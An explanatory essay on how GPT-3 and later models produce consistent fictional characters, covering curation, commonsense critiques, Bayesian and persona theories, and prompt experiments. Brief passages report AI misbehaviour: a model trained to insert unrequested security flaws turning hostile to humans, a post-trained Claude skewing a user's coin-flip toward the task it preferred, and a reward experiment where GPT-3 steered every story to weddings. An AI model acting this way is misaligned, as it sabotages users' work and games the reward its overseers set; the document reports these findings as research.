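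Another remedy is to pin a note about the character to the prompt, so that the program includes the same few sentences every time it asks for a continuation, however long the story has become. AI Dungeon originally called this feature "Memory". The current version, described in AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?*, combines the story text with pinned plot essentials, an author's note and "story cards", which are reminders that the program includes when they are relevant. It also writes summaries automatically and keeps a bank of memories.

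All of these reminders take up space. Pinning all of Renn's prompt in a 1,000-token window like Dragon's would use more than an eighth of the window on every turn. Windows are far longer now, but AI Dungeon still describes context length as one of the biggest limitations of language models, partly because longer contexts cost more to process.

Sabeti found GPT-3 better at writing the next event than at producing an overarching plot, and had trouble steering stories to an ending. Gwern suggested having the model write a summary and then expand each line of it, and later pointed to Dramatron, a system from the AI company DeepMind that writes screenplays this way.

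### Characters who suspected they were being written

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety startup Conjecture, noticed that with the right prompts, characters gradually came to suspect that they were in a story produced by some kind of machine, and sometimes made good guesses about what kind. Scott Alexander writes in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* that this happened most often after the model made a mistake, such as having a character in a Victorian story take out her cell phone.

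The proposed explanation is that GPT-3 continues a text as if a person had written all of it, including the phone. A person who puts a phone in a Victorian story is probably writing about a dream or a simulation, so the likely continuation has the characters notice that something is wrong. Even one phone included by mistake would be enough to change the kind of story GPT-3 continues. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 Victorian stories are about dreams, simulations or time travel, and 20 of those include a phone. If only two of the remaining 99,900 include one by accident, then 20 of the 22 stories with phones, or 91%, are about dreams, simulations or time travel.

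"Barry" contains a mild example of the same thing. The man claims that he caught pneumonia because it was in the water, and Death asks, "HOW CAN WATER HAVE PNEUMONIA?" The question turns the mistake into a joke and makes Death seem sharper. But Sabeti may have picked this continuation because it rescued the scene.

Alexander's main example is a Harry Potter story in which Professor Quirrell describes spirits who are self-aware only on the pages of a magical book. Alexander calls it a "rigged demo". Janus had built Loom, a program that displays a story as a tree of alternative continuations, and spent a long time choosing among the branches. Janus then picked a favourite, and Alexander quoted the best parts of it. Nobody reported how often characters became suspicious without this kind of selection.

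Some cases needed less selection. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a word or sentence, then generated text saying that a language model had written the passage. In one sample, a string of "and"s ends with a sentence about how to use GPT-2. The training data included web pages that discussed GPT-2 and quoted its repetitive output, so repetition made similar commentary likely to follow. The sample names GPT-2 rather than GPT-3, which supports this explanation over the idea that GPT-3 had insight into its own workings.

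### How much the users contributed

The best numbers on selection come from Gwern, who judged GPT-3's fiction by how many samples a person had to read to find one worth showing.

| Model | Poems read for each one kept |
|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2, 117 million parameters | A few hundred |
| Largest GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-3, once the prompt was working | 3 to 5 |

This is a big improvement, especially since Gwern had fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry and used GPT-3 without fine-tuning. But the figures are one enthusiast's estimates, they cover poems rather than stories, and they leave out the work of finding a good prompt. Gwern guessed that each sample on the page had been chosen from about two attempts on average, and said the samples were only minimally edited.

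"Barry" involved much heavier selection. Sabeti wrote none of the story after the prompt, but towards the end was looking at 60 to 120 suggestions for each decision, mainly to steer the plot towards a particular resolution. Even light selection can hide many failures when it happens at every step. If four in five continuations make sense, a 20-step story written without selection would almost certainly contain a bad step, while a user with twelve options at each step would almost always find a good one. GPT-3 could produce every passage in the finished story, but the user may be responsible for how they fit together.

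OpenAI's service also had an automatic selection setting, which generated several continuations and kept the one the model gave the highest overall probability. Gwern found that this seemed to raise the quality of the smaller models towards that of the largest, but made repetition and memorised poems more common on the largest. No one gave GPT-3, a smaller model and a human writer the same prompts and the same amount of selection, so these posts can't be used to separate the model's contribution from the user's, which would take controlled ratings of stories.

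GPT-3 also reproduced memorised text when asked for something new. When Gwern's prompt asked for Harry Potter in the style of George Orwell, GPT-3 returned the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and did not mention Harry. The Edgar Allan Poe version began with a long stretch of "The Raven", and no setting produced a new version of "Jabberwocky". A sonnet about the Forth Bridge was largely a collage of famous lines by other poets. When asked what the poem had to do with the bridge, the character GPT-3 was writing conceded that it was not about the bridge but maintained that it was on the subject of the bridge.

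Pratchett's Death speaks in capitals throughout the *Discworld* novels, so the character's most consistent trait was probably in the training data. GPT-3 may therefore deserve less credit for Death's voice in "Barry". The exchange of voices between Death and Barry is harder to explain by copying. Invented people with invented histories are also harder to explain this way, which makes them better tests than famous ones.

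### The sceptics and the reply to them

Selected examples can also make a model look worse than it is. In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a sharp critique, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They accepted that GPT-3 could produce "entertaining surrealist fiction" but argued that its grasp of the world was too poor to trust. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests.

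Each test was the start of a short story. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers decides to wear a bathing suit to court. A third tested whether the model could follow what two people want. Janet plans to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3 had Penny add that he "will get a top", which contradicts her objection.

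Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing about the things the words refer to. In their view, it wrote a death after the juice because similar phrases come before a death in other texts. Summers-Stay compared the model to an improv actor who never breaks character and has only read about the world in books. For fiction, the lawyer's bathing suit is a minor failure, since it would suit a farce. Penny's failure is more serious, because a character who forgets mid-speech why she is speaking doesn't work in any genre.

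The full record is more mixed than the article. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the tests to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon first and dropped the ones it answered reasonably. Most prompts ran at two settings, one that always took the most probable token and one with some randomness. For at least two of the six failures in the article, the other setting produced a success. In one, the narrator stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the article quotes a continuation that turns to the Cremation Association of North America. At the other setting, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.

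Gwern replied to such critics that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failure may be due to a bad prompt, too few examples or an unlucky draw, so the test should be whether any prompt works. Summers-Stay found evidence for this by giving GPT-3 questions that had failed on AI Dungeon, half of which it solved. Gwern also reported that better prompts raised GPT-3's score to over 70% on Word in Context, the test on which Brown and colleagues had found it no better than chance.

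If one more prompt might always succeed, no failure could count against the model. A successful prompt may also have given the answer away. Marcus and Davis showed that GPT-3 got the juice question right when the prompt explained that some mixtures are harmless and offered a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". A model that guessed would be right half the time, and if a user tried five wordings, it would get at least one right about 97% of the time. Marcus and Davis also pointed out that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

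Gwern's argument is stronger for fiction than for questions with two possible answers. Nobody gets a page of new, consistent dialogue by luck, so even one such page shows that the model can write it under some conditions, though not how often it will. Measuring that would require fixing the prompt beforehand, running it many times and counting every result. Apart from Sabeti's twenty openings, almost none of the early posts came close to doing this.

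Two years later, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 of their examples on a newer version, text-davinci-002. It succeeded on 40 (50%), compared with 45% in 2020. Scott Alexander had retested six of the published failures and found four answers correct, but Davis and Marcus noted that retesting failures can detect only improvement. The newer version failed some examples that the 2020 model had passed. For example, when told that two of six frogs leave a log and three join, the 2020 model correctly said there were seven, but the 2022 model said five.

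Davis and Marcus also found the newer version less bizarre, less likely to wander off the subject and much less variable. It had gone through post-training, and Janus had noticed a similar loss of variety in post-trained versions. One of them nearly always chose 63 when asked for a random number. Janus also told Alexander about an experiment at OpenAI that rewarded GPT-3 for cheerful text. The model ended up steering every prompt towards a wedding party. Once, it inserted a section break and started a new chapter at a wedding.

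## Theories of why text prediction produces characters

Most explanations of GPT-3's characters start from the observation that what people say next depends on who they are, what they know and what they want. A text usually contains only indirect evidence of these things, but a predictor that uses this evidence will on average give a higher probability to the words that actually follow. Training adjusts the model to raise that probability, so it should lead the model to infer what sort of person is speaking.

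Researchers disagree about this argument. Some treat it as a near-literal description of what the network computes, and others as a useful way to talk about the network's behaviour. Still others think that patterns in the wording could produce the same behaviour without a model of a person.

### Prediction as a guess about who is speaking

A latent variable is something the text does not state, such as a speaker's temperament, that would explain the text and help to predict how it continues. If $z$ stands for the latent variable, the probability of the next words is a sum over its possible values:

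$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{next} \mid z, \text{text}) \, P(z \mid \text{text})$$

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the continuous version of this formula for the next turn in a conversation, with $z$ covering the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

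$$P(z \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{text} \mid z) \, P(z)$$

A type of person therefore gains weight to the extent that such a person would have produced what is already on the page.

In an invented example, a story opens with a lodger called Nell. She is timid in 70% of stories that open this way and bold in the other 30%. She hears a noise in the cellar and goes down alone.

| | Timid Nell | Bold Nell |
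|---|---|---|
| Probability before the act | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that she goes down alone | 10% | 60% |
| Product of the two | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Probability after the act | 28% | 72% |
| Chance that she tells a stranger at breakfast, "That's my chair" | 5% | 50% |

Without the cellar, the probability of the line about the chair is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 18.5%. With it, the probability is 0.28 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.50, or 37.4%. If Nell does say the line, the loss on it falls from 1.69 to 0.98. The cellar changes the prediction only because both events depend on Nell's temperament. If she had woken the landlord instead, the probability that she is bold would have dropped to 16%.

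The same arithmetic applies when the model is writing. Nell may start with no settled temperament and acquire one because random sampling produced a sentence in which she goes down the stairs.

The formula shows why inferring a character would help GPT-3, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 does this, because the formula is an identity that holds for any predictor with the right probabilities, however it gets them. A huge table of how often the chair line follows the cellar scene would also give 37.4%, with no entry for boldness.

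### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turned the argument into a theorem about few-shot prompting. Its example prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". Short biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts them well has to infer that the text is a biography, and the prompt relies on that inference.

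The proof assumes that each training document was generated by choosing a hidden "concept" at random and then running a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between unseen states and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probability of each move. The proof also assumes that the language model has learned the resulting probabilities perfectly, and that all the examples in a prompt share one concept that occurred in training.

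The difficulty is that prompts do not look like training documents. In a real biography, "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so the join between two examples is misleading even though each example is informative. Xie and colleagues proved that if the information in each example outweighs the error from the joins, the model's top answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is

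$$\exp(n \cdot r_n)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles at −0.5, the wrong concept has less than 1% of the right one's weight after ten examples. Where two concepts are too alike to separate, the remaining error still shrinks as the examples get longer.

They tested this on an artificial language with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Small transformers became more accurate with more examples (up to 64) and with longer ones. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, improved in the same way and were more accurate than the transformers. Examples stopped helping when the training data had only one concept or when its transitions were random. Models trained on the artificial language also showed some of GPT-3's oddities. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy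 by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings the first few examples lowered accuracy before more of them raised it, much as happened with GPT-3 on LAMBADA.

A character can serve as the concept, since it is a hidden cause that many sentences in a document share. But in-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts that were absent from the training data. That makes it harder to explain invented characters such as Odile Renn, the clock-mender in the earlier example, who appeared in no document GPT-3 was trained on. The theorem does not cover such cases, but Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by splitting them into familiar parts and recombining them. Renn would then be a new mixture of a trade, a curt manner and a lost inheritance, all of which are common in fiction.

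### Whether real models update as a Bayesian would

The theorem describes an ideal predictor. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether real language models satisfy the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Any Bayesian predictor must satisfy this property when the order of the data doesn't matter, as with coin flips. Suppose a model is given 50 flips, generates more, and adds them to its input as if they were real. The generated flips contain no new information, so the model's forecast should stay the same on average.

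Falck and colleagues tested models including GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. When the models made up 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but with 100 flips, more fell outside it. Most also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closest to passing on the coin flips. Falck and colleagues thought post-training might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on that test.

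The order of events in a story matters, unlike the order of coin flips, so this test does not apply directly to fiction. The problem with long runs is more relevant, because a model writing a story generates each new passage from text that includes its own earlier output. Falck and colleagues note that even rare lapses become likely over a long run, and the same is true of rare contradictions in a long story.

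Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact Bayesians, because reordering the same examples changes their predictions. They measured how much worse this makes the predictions. After 256 coin-flip outcomes, two Qwen2.5 models (with a small adjustment to rule out probabilities near zero) were worse than an exact Bayesian by only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, where a fair flip carries one bit. The models' forecasts were also closer to Bayesian ones than to simple running frequencies, especially after few observations.

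Other tests had mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes most errors to poor starting beliefs rather than faulty updating, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models update more consistently. But in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to the middle, while large ones often went too far towards certainty. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule but do much better when they can reason at length and run code, neither of which was available to GPT-3 in 2020.

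In one *BayesBench* task, models had to infer which of four types a user was from the user's film ratings, then predict their rating for another film. Larger models identified the type better, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Writing a story requires similar inference and prediction, and a model could infer that Nell is bold but still write her a timid line.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a character. They gave Llama 3.1, a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters, up to 128 example answers from someone with a particular outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning. As the number of examples grew, the probability that the model's answers matched that outlook stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off.

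Bayes' rule produces this S-shape because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. If a trait starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each act multiplies them by six, as the cellar did for Nell, the probabilities are:

| Acts so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the trait | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18% | 56% | 89% | 98% |

A formula of this kind predicted the model's answers in conditions left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. It fit only if total evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas Bayes' rule counts each independent piece of evidence in full. The model's updating therefore resembled Bayes' rule with evidence given less than full weight, which probably describes real models better than either exact Bayesian or non-Bayesian updating.

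### Inferring the person behind the text

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, applied the latent-variable idea to people. He argued that models predicting text sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people in the text, and that these representations influence what the models write, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

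This may explain why GPT-3, which learned from a web full of contradictions, could write characters whose beliefs were mostly consistent. Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, whose type is not given. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long.

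Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with A, 33% with B, and 36% only with O, close to the equal shares in training. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network learned that a single article is only as inconsistent as its author. A probe, a simple classifier that tests for information in a network's activations, identified the author's type with 98% accuracy halfway through new articles. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A's articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

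Andreas had a post-trained version of GPT-3 continue a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story introduced Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat was new to the demonstration, Pat expected the ball to land first, and the narration pointed out the mistake. But the same version also wrote a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and whose mother "always made it for me when I was a child". Andreas treats such contradictions as failures to infer an author who could have meant the whole passage.

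Lin and colleagues, whose results Andreas reports, tested the model on questions that invite common misconceptions. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%, which still left about 42% wrong. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to below 20%. The model's weights were the same each time, so it had information that it used only when the implied speaker would have used it.

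In fiction, the latent variable has at least two layers, because a story has an author as well as characters. The words "award winning" in Arram Sabeti's prompts changed the implied author. The sample answers in Odile Renn's interview establish her character. A clumsy sentence from Renn could be evidence about the implied author or about Renn.

### Simulators and role play

Janus, who collected the stories in which characters suspected they were being written, proposed in 2022 that a language model is a simulator and that its characters are "simulacra", the things it simulates. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds develop this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe the simulator as the trained network, the procedure that draws tokens and the interface around them, and hold that it has no beliefs or goals of its own. A character can appear to have them, but it exists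 only while the simulator is running.

Andreas makes claims about what the network represents, while the simulator view is mainly about whether to attribute the aims in a text to the model or to its characters. On this view, when two characters argue, neither position is the model's own, and a villain's aims are not the model's hidden aims. The view fits a base model well, because the training task covered every kind of speaker and did not favor any of them. However, the metaphor does not establish that a network has no goals, which is an empirical question.

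Shanahan and colleagues also describe chatbots as role-playing, but warn that the comparison with an actor is misleading in one respect, because an actor has studied a part beforehand. The model is more like an improviser who keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as the text goes on.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. Suppose the user gives up, and the chatbot says the object was a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a kettle instead, which fits all the answers equally well. This could not happen if it had settled on the teapot at the start.

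Similarly, GPT-3 could write several pages of suspicious behaviour in a murder mystery before any murderer was chosen, and the murderer could differ each time the last page was sampled. To fix this, Shanahan and colleagues suggest having the chatbot record its choice in text the user does not see. Fable did something similar for Lucy by putting her secret wish in the outline at the top of the prompt.

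Kang and colleagues also point out that a short description fits many people, so two runs from the same description may add conflicting traits. They do not count this as an error, and advise adding each new trait to the prompt so that later text can stay consistent with it.

Kang and colleagues also compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. The base models predicted human conversation about as well as their own output, while the post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human conversation much less well. They infer that post-training weakens the link between the context and the speaker, so that one assistant-like voice dominates. If so, the idea of a broad mixture of characters fits the GPT-3 of 2020 better than it fits most later assistants.

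### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, extended these ideas to modern assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). In their account, a model learns during its initial training to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Someone chatting with an AI assistant is, in their view, mostly dealing with this character. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and Janus.

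Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a very short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. They argue that writing this requires a model of what Linda and David each believe and want, and of the story's implied author. The story does keep Linda's ignorance separate from David's knowledge, an improvement on GPT-3's story in which Penny contradicted herself about Jack's top. But betrayal by a rival is a familiar plot, and a single example cannot show how the model produced the story.

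The theory's predictions about training are better evidence. According to the theory, each reply in the training data is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is, as the cellar was evidence about Nell. Other researchers had found that training a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked made it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. The same replies did not have this effect when the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The theory accounts for this because a person who sabotages code is probably malicious, while one who writes insecure code on request is just being obliging. It is hard to explain the difference by the wording of the replies, which was identical.

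Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character is the only agent. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system, neutral about whatever runs on it. In between, a simple "router" chooses among personas, perhaps to keep users engaged, even if no persona has that aim. They also consider whether an implied author, or the story itself, may direct events. For example, a plot may lead towards a character's corruption even if the character doesn't plan it.

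In one experiment, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 it would get a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. The message stopped before giving the result, and the model had to complete it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability, but the post-trained model favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred, even though it was writing the user's words.

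However, when a request for a poem about cats was sent to Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual chat formatting, the model continued with the technical contents of a notebook file, as a base model might. Marks and colleagues do not think these observations settle the matter. The even split in the base model is more relevant to GPT-3, and it gives no sign of a hidden preference behind the characters.

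### What novels add

If a model learns about characters by predicting people, text full of people should be especially useful. Roland and So tested this in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) with BERT, a model Google released in 2018. They trained one copy on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels, then hid words in new passages and had both copies guess them.

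| Test passages | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% correct | 63% correct |
| Novels | 54% correct | 66% correct |

The copy trained with novels did slightly worse on Wikipedia overall but better on a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want" and "would". It was worse on proper names such as "Michelle". Roland and So point out that a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced, so predicting it well depends on keeping track of people.

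They then took passages from novels that neither copy had seen, ranked them by how much the training on fiction had helped, and kept the top passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had several characters talking, touching or thinking about each other. In one, a man clenches his jaw and a woman in a hospital bed takes it as a sign that he wants to argue.

This fits the theory, but many pages of popular fiction have two people in a scene, so the fifty passages would need a comparison with low-ranked ones. Wikipedia also has little dialogue, so some of the gain on "you" and "would" may come from learning how conversation is written rather than from learning about the people speaking.

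BERT also differs from GPT-3 in that it predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, while GPT-3 uses only the text before it. BERT can therefore use a later sentence to identify who "she" is. Roland and So's results can show that novels contain more information about people than Wikipedia does, and that this information helps a transformer predict words. But they cannot show how much of GPT-3's ability came from books, since the web pages in its training data also contained conversations and stories, or whether GPT-3 used what it learned to keep a character consistent over several pages.

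### The case that patterns of words are enough

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument against attributing understanding to language models, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, however much text it is given, because it has access only to form.

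Their thought experiment has two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can reply with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't give a useful reply.

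Bender and Koller's argument can explain why a character seems convincing. The octopus in their thought experiment impersonates an islander, and its messages make sense because the islander receiving them reads sense into them. Readers of GPT-3's fiction may likewise supply a motive wherever the words allow one. The argument also implies that the character will break down in situations unlike any in the training text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning if it were trained on text together with something outside the text.

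Andreas replies that people with intentions wrote the training text, so it contains traces of those intentions. The toy encyclopedia supports this only partly, because the beliefs in it are lists of statements. A network that recovers the author's type has found a pattern in form, which Bender and Koller never said was impossible.

The boat that Odile Renn's father lost at cards is fictional, so there are no facts about it outside the text. To keep Renn consistent, a model needs to learn how statements relate to each other, for example that someone saving to buy a boat does not yet own it. A model might learn this from text alone without learning what "boat" means in Bender and Koller's sense. Their argument is therefore stronger against the claim that GPT-3 understood its stories than against the claim that it kept track of the characters in them.

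A more direct challenge is that the model may not track people at all. The table that links going into the cellar to the line about the chair needs no concept of boldness. A literal table could not cover much variety, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a person give more than a million combinations. But a network could add up many small cues instead. Going into the cellar would make the chair line a little more likely, slamming a door would make it a little more likely still, and so on.

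Here the two sides nearly agree. In the example of Nell, evidence multiplies the odds that she is bold, which is the same as adding to the logarithm of those odds. A network that adds up the right cues has therefore in effect calculated how likely she is to be bold. The two sides still disagree about whether the network calculates this once and uses the result wherever it matters, or has a separate set of cues for every line she might say.

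### Predictions about the inside of a network

The output alone is often not enough to distinguish these theories, because a good enough set of cues can imitate an inferred character. But the theories make different predictions about the network's activations. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the network represents its characters, so the role-play entry below extends their argument.

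| Theory | Expected inside the network | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Bayesian inference (Xie and colleagues) | A measure of how well each concept fits, which changes with every example and does not depend on exact wording | Examples improve the output while no such measure changes |
| Models of agents (Andreas) | Readable beliefs and aims that change the later text when researchers alter them | A probe can read them, but altering them has no effect |
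| Simulator (Janus) | The same machinery at work for opposed characters, with no goal that outlasts them | A goal that shapes the text whoever is speaking |
| Role play (Shanahan and colleagues) | Several possible secrets still open before the text reveals one | A single secret, fixed early, that almost every rerun reveals |
| Persona selection (Marks and colleagues) | An Assistant built from traits that the base model already represented | Assistant traits with no counterpart in the base model |
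| Surface regularities | Many separate links between phrases | One alteration that changes many unrelated acts to suit a trait |

The prediction about role play follows partly from how the network runs. The same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding errors. If one rerun names a teapot and another from the same point names a kettle, the difference came from the random draw. The activations before the draw therefore cannot have fixed the answer, though they could have made the teapot more likely.

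Bigelow and colleagues tested a prediction about combining prompting with an intervention, which alters the activations while the model runs. If examples add to the log odds of a persona, pushing the activations towards that persona should also add a fixed amount, so the model should need fewer examples to reach the steep part of the curve. Llama 3.1 behaved this way, which is hard to explain if the examples and the push act on unrelated parts of the network.

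Detecting a trait in the activations is weaker evidence than changing it. A probe might classify Nell as bold only because it responds to the word "cellar", which would also fit the surface account. A stronger test would be to train the probe on stories without cellars, use it to find the direction in the activations that represents boldness, and push Nell's activations in that direction in a story where she has not yet done anything. If she then claims her chair, argues about the rent and investigates the noise, separate links between phrases would be a poor explanation.

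## Experiments on how examples in a prompt change the output

Examples in a prompt may improve GPT-3's output by teaching it a new task, or only by showing it which task to do from those it learned in training. Brown and colleagues left the question open, but they thought GPT-3 probably learned from the prompt how to use made-up words and must have learned to translate in training. In fiction, a few sample lines might give the model a character that was not in its training data, or might only point it towards a familiar type.

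### Replacing the examples with a better prompt

If examples only identify a task, a well-worded prompt should work without them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* by having Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3, translate French into English. Their plainest prompt contained only the French sentence and the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon.

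| Prompt | Examples | Babbage's score | Curie's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's layout | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's layout | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon prompt | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon prompt | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon prompt | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Introduces a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With Curie, the colon prompt did better with no examples than OpenAI's layout did with ten. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered the score by almost six points. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the output that the model had treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one narrative, so the example's meaning leaked into the translation. Something similar may have happened in Gwern's folk tale, where a cat befriends an AI from the prompt's introduction.

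Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples mainly locate a task the model already knows. Translation suits this argument because nobody could learn French from ten sentences. Examples were still useful. With 64 examples, OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 38.3 for one with 13 billion, both higher than the score of any prompt in the table.

### Examples with the wrong answers

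In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in a prompt's examples with randomly chosen labels. In a typical test, where each example is a film review labelled "positive" or "negative", a glowing review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets, this usually lowered scores by no more than five percentage points, and most models still did better than with no examples. The result also held for GPT-3, though they tested it on only six datasets.

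The researchers then changed other features of the examples. In three of four set-ups, replacing the review texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Examples with only texts or only labels were no better overall than no examples. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout.

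Random labels are a weak test, though, because half are right by chance when there are only two possible labels. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that flipping the labels usually made predictions significantly worse.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that the effect of flipping the labels on the examples in a prompt depends on the model. On tasks with two labels, a model keeps its usual accuracy if it ignores the flipped labels and gets most answers wrong if it follows them. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it was right 90.3% of the time when it ignored the flipped labels and 9.7% of the time when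 it followed them, it followed them on about 84% of questions.

Accuracy fell only to about chance for all four sizes of the original GPT-3. It fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM, but not below chance for a version trained to follow instructions. That training seems to have made the model rely more on the labels' usual meanings. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other families of models and again found that larger models followed flipped labels more.

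In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets to test recognising a task separately from learning one.

| Labels in the examples | Label after a glowing review | What the examples allow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognising the task and learning from the pairs |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognising the task only |
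| Abstract | A number, such as 1, that stands for "positive" throughout the prompt | Learning the pairs |

With random labels, accuracy was about the same for small and large models and for few and many examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with the correct ones.

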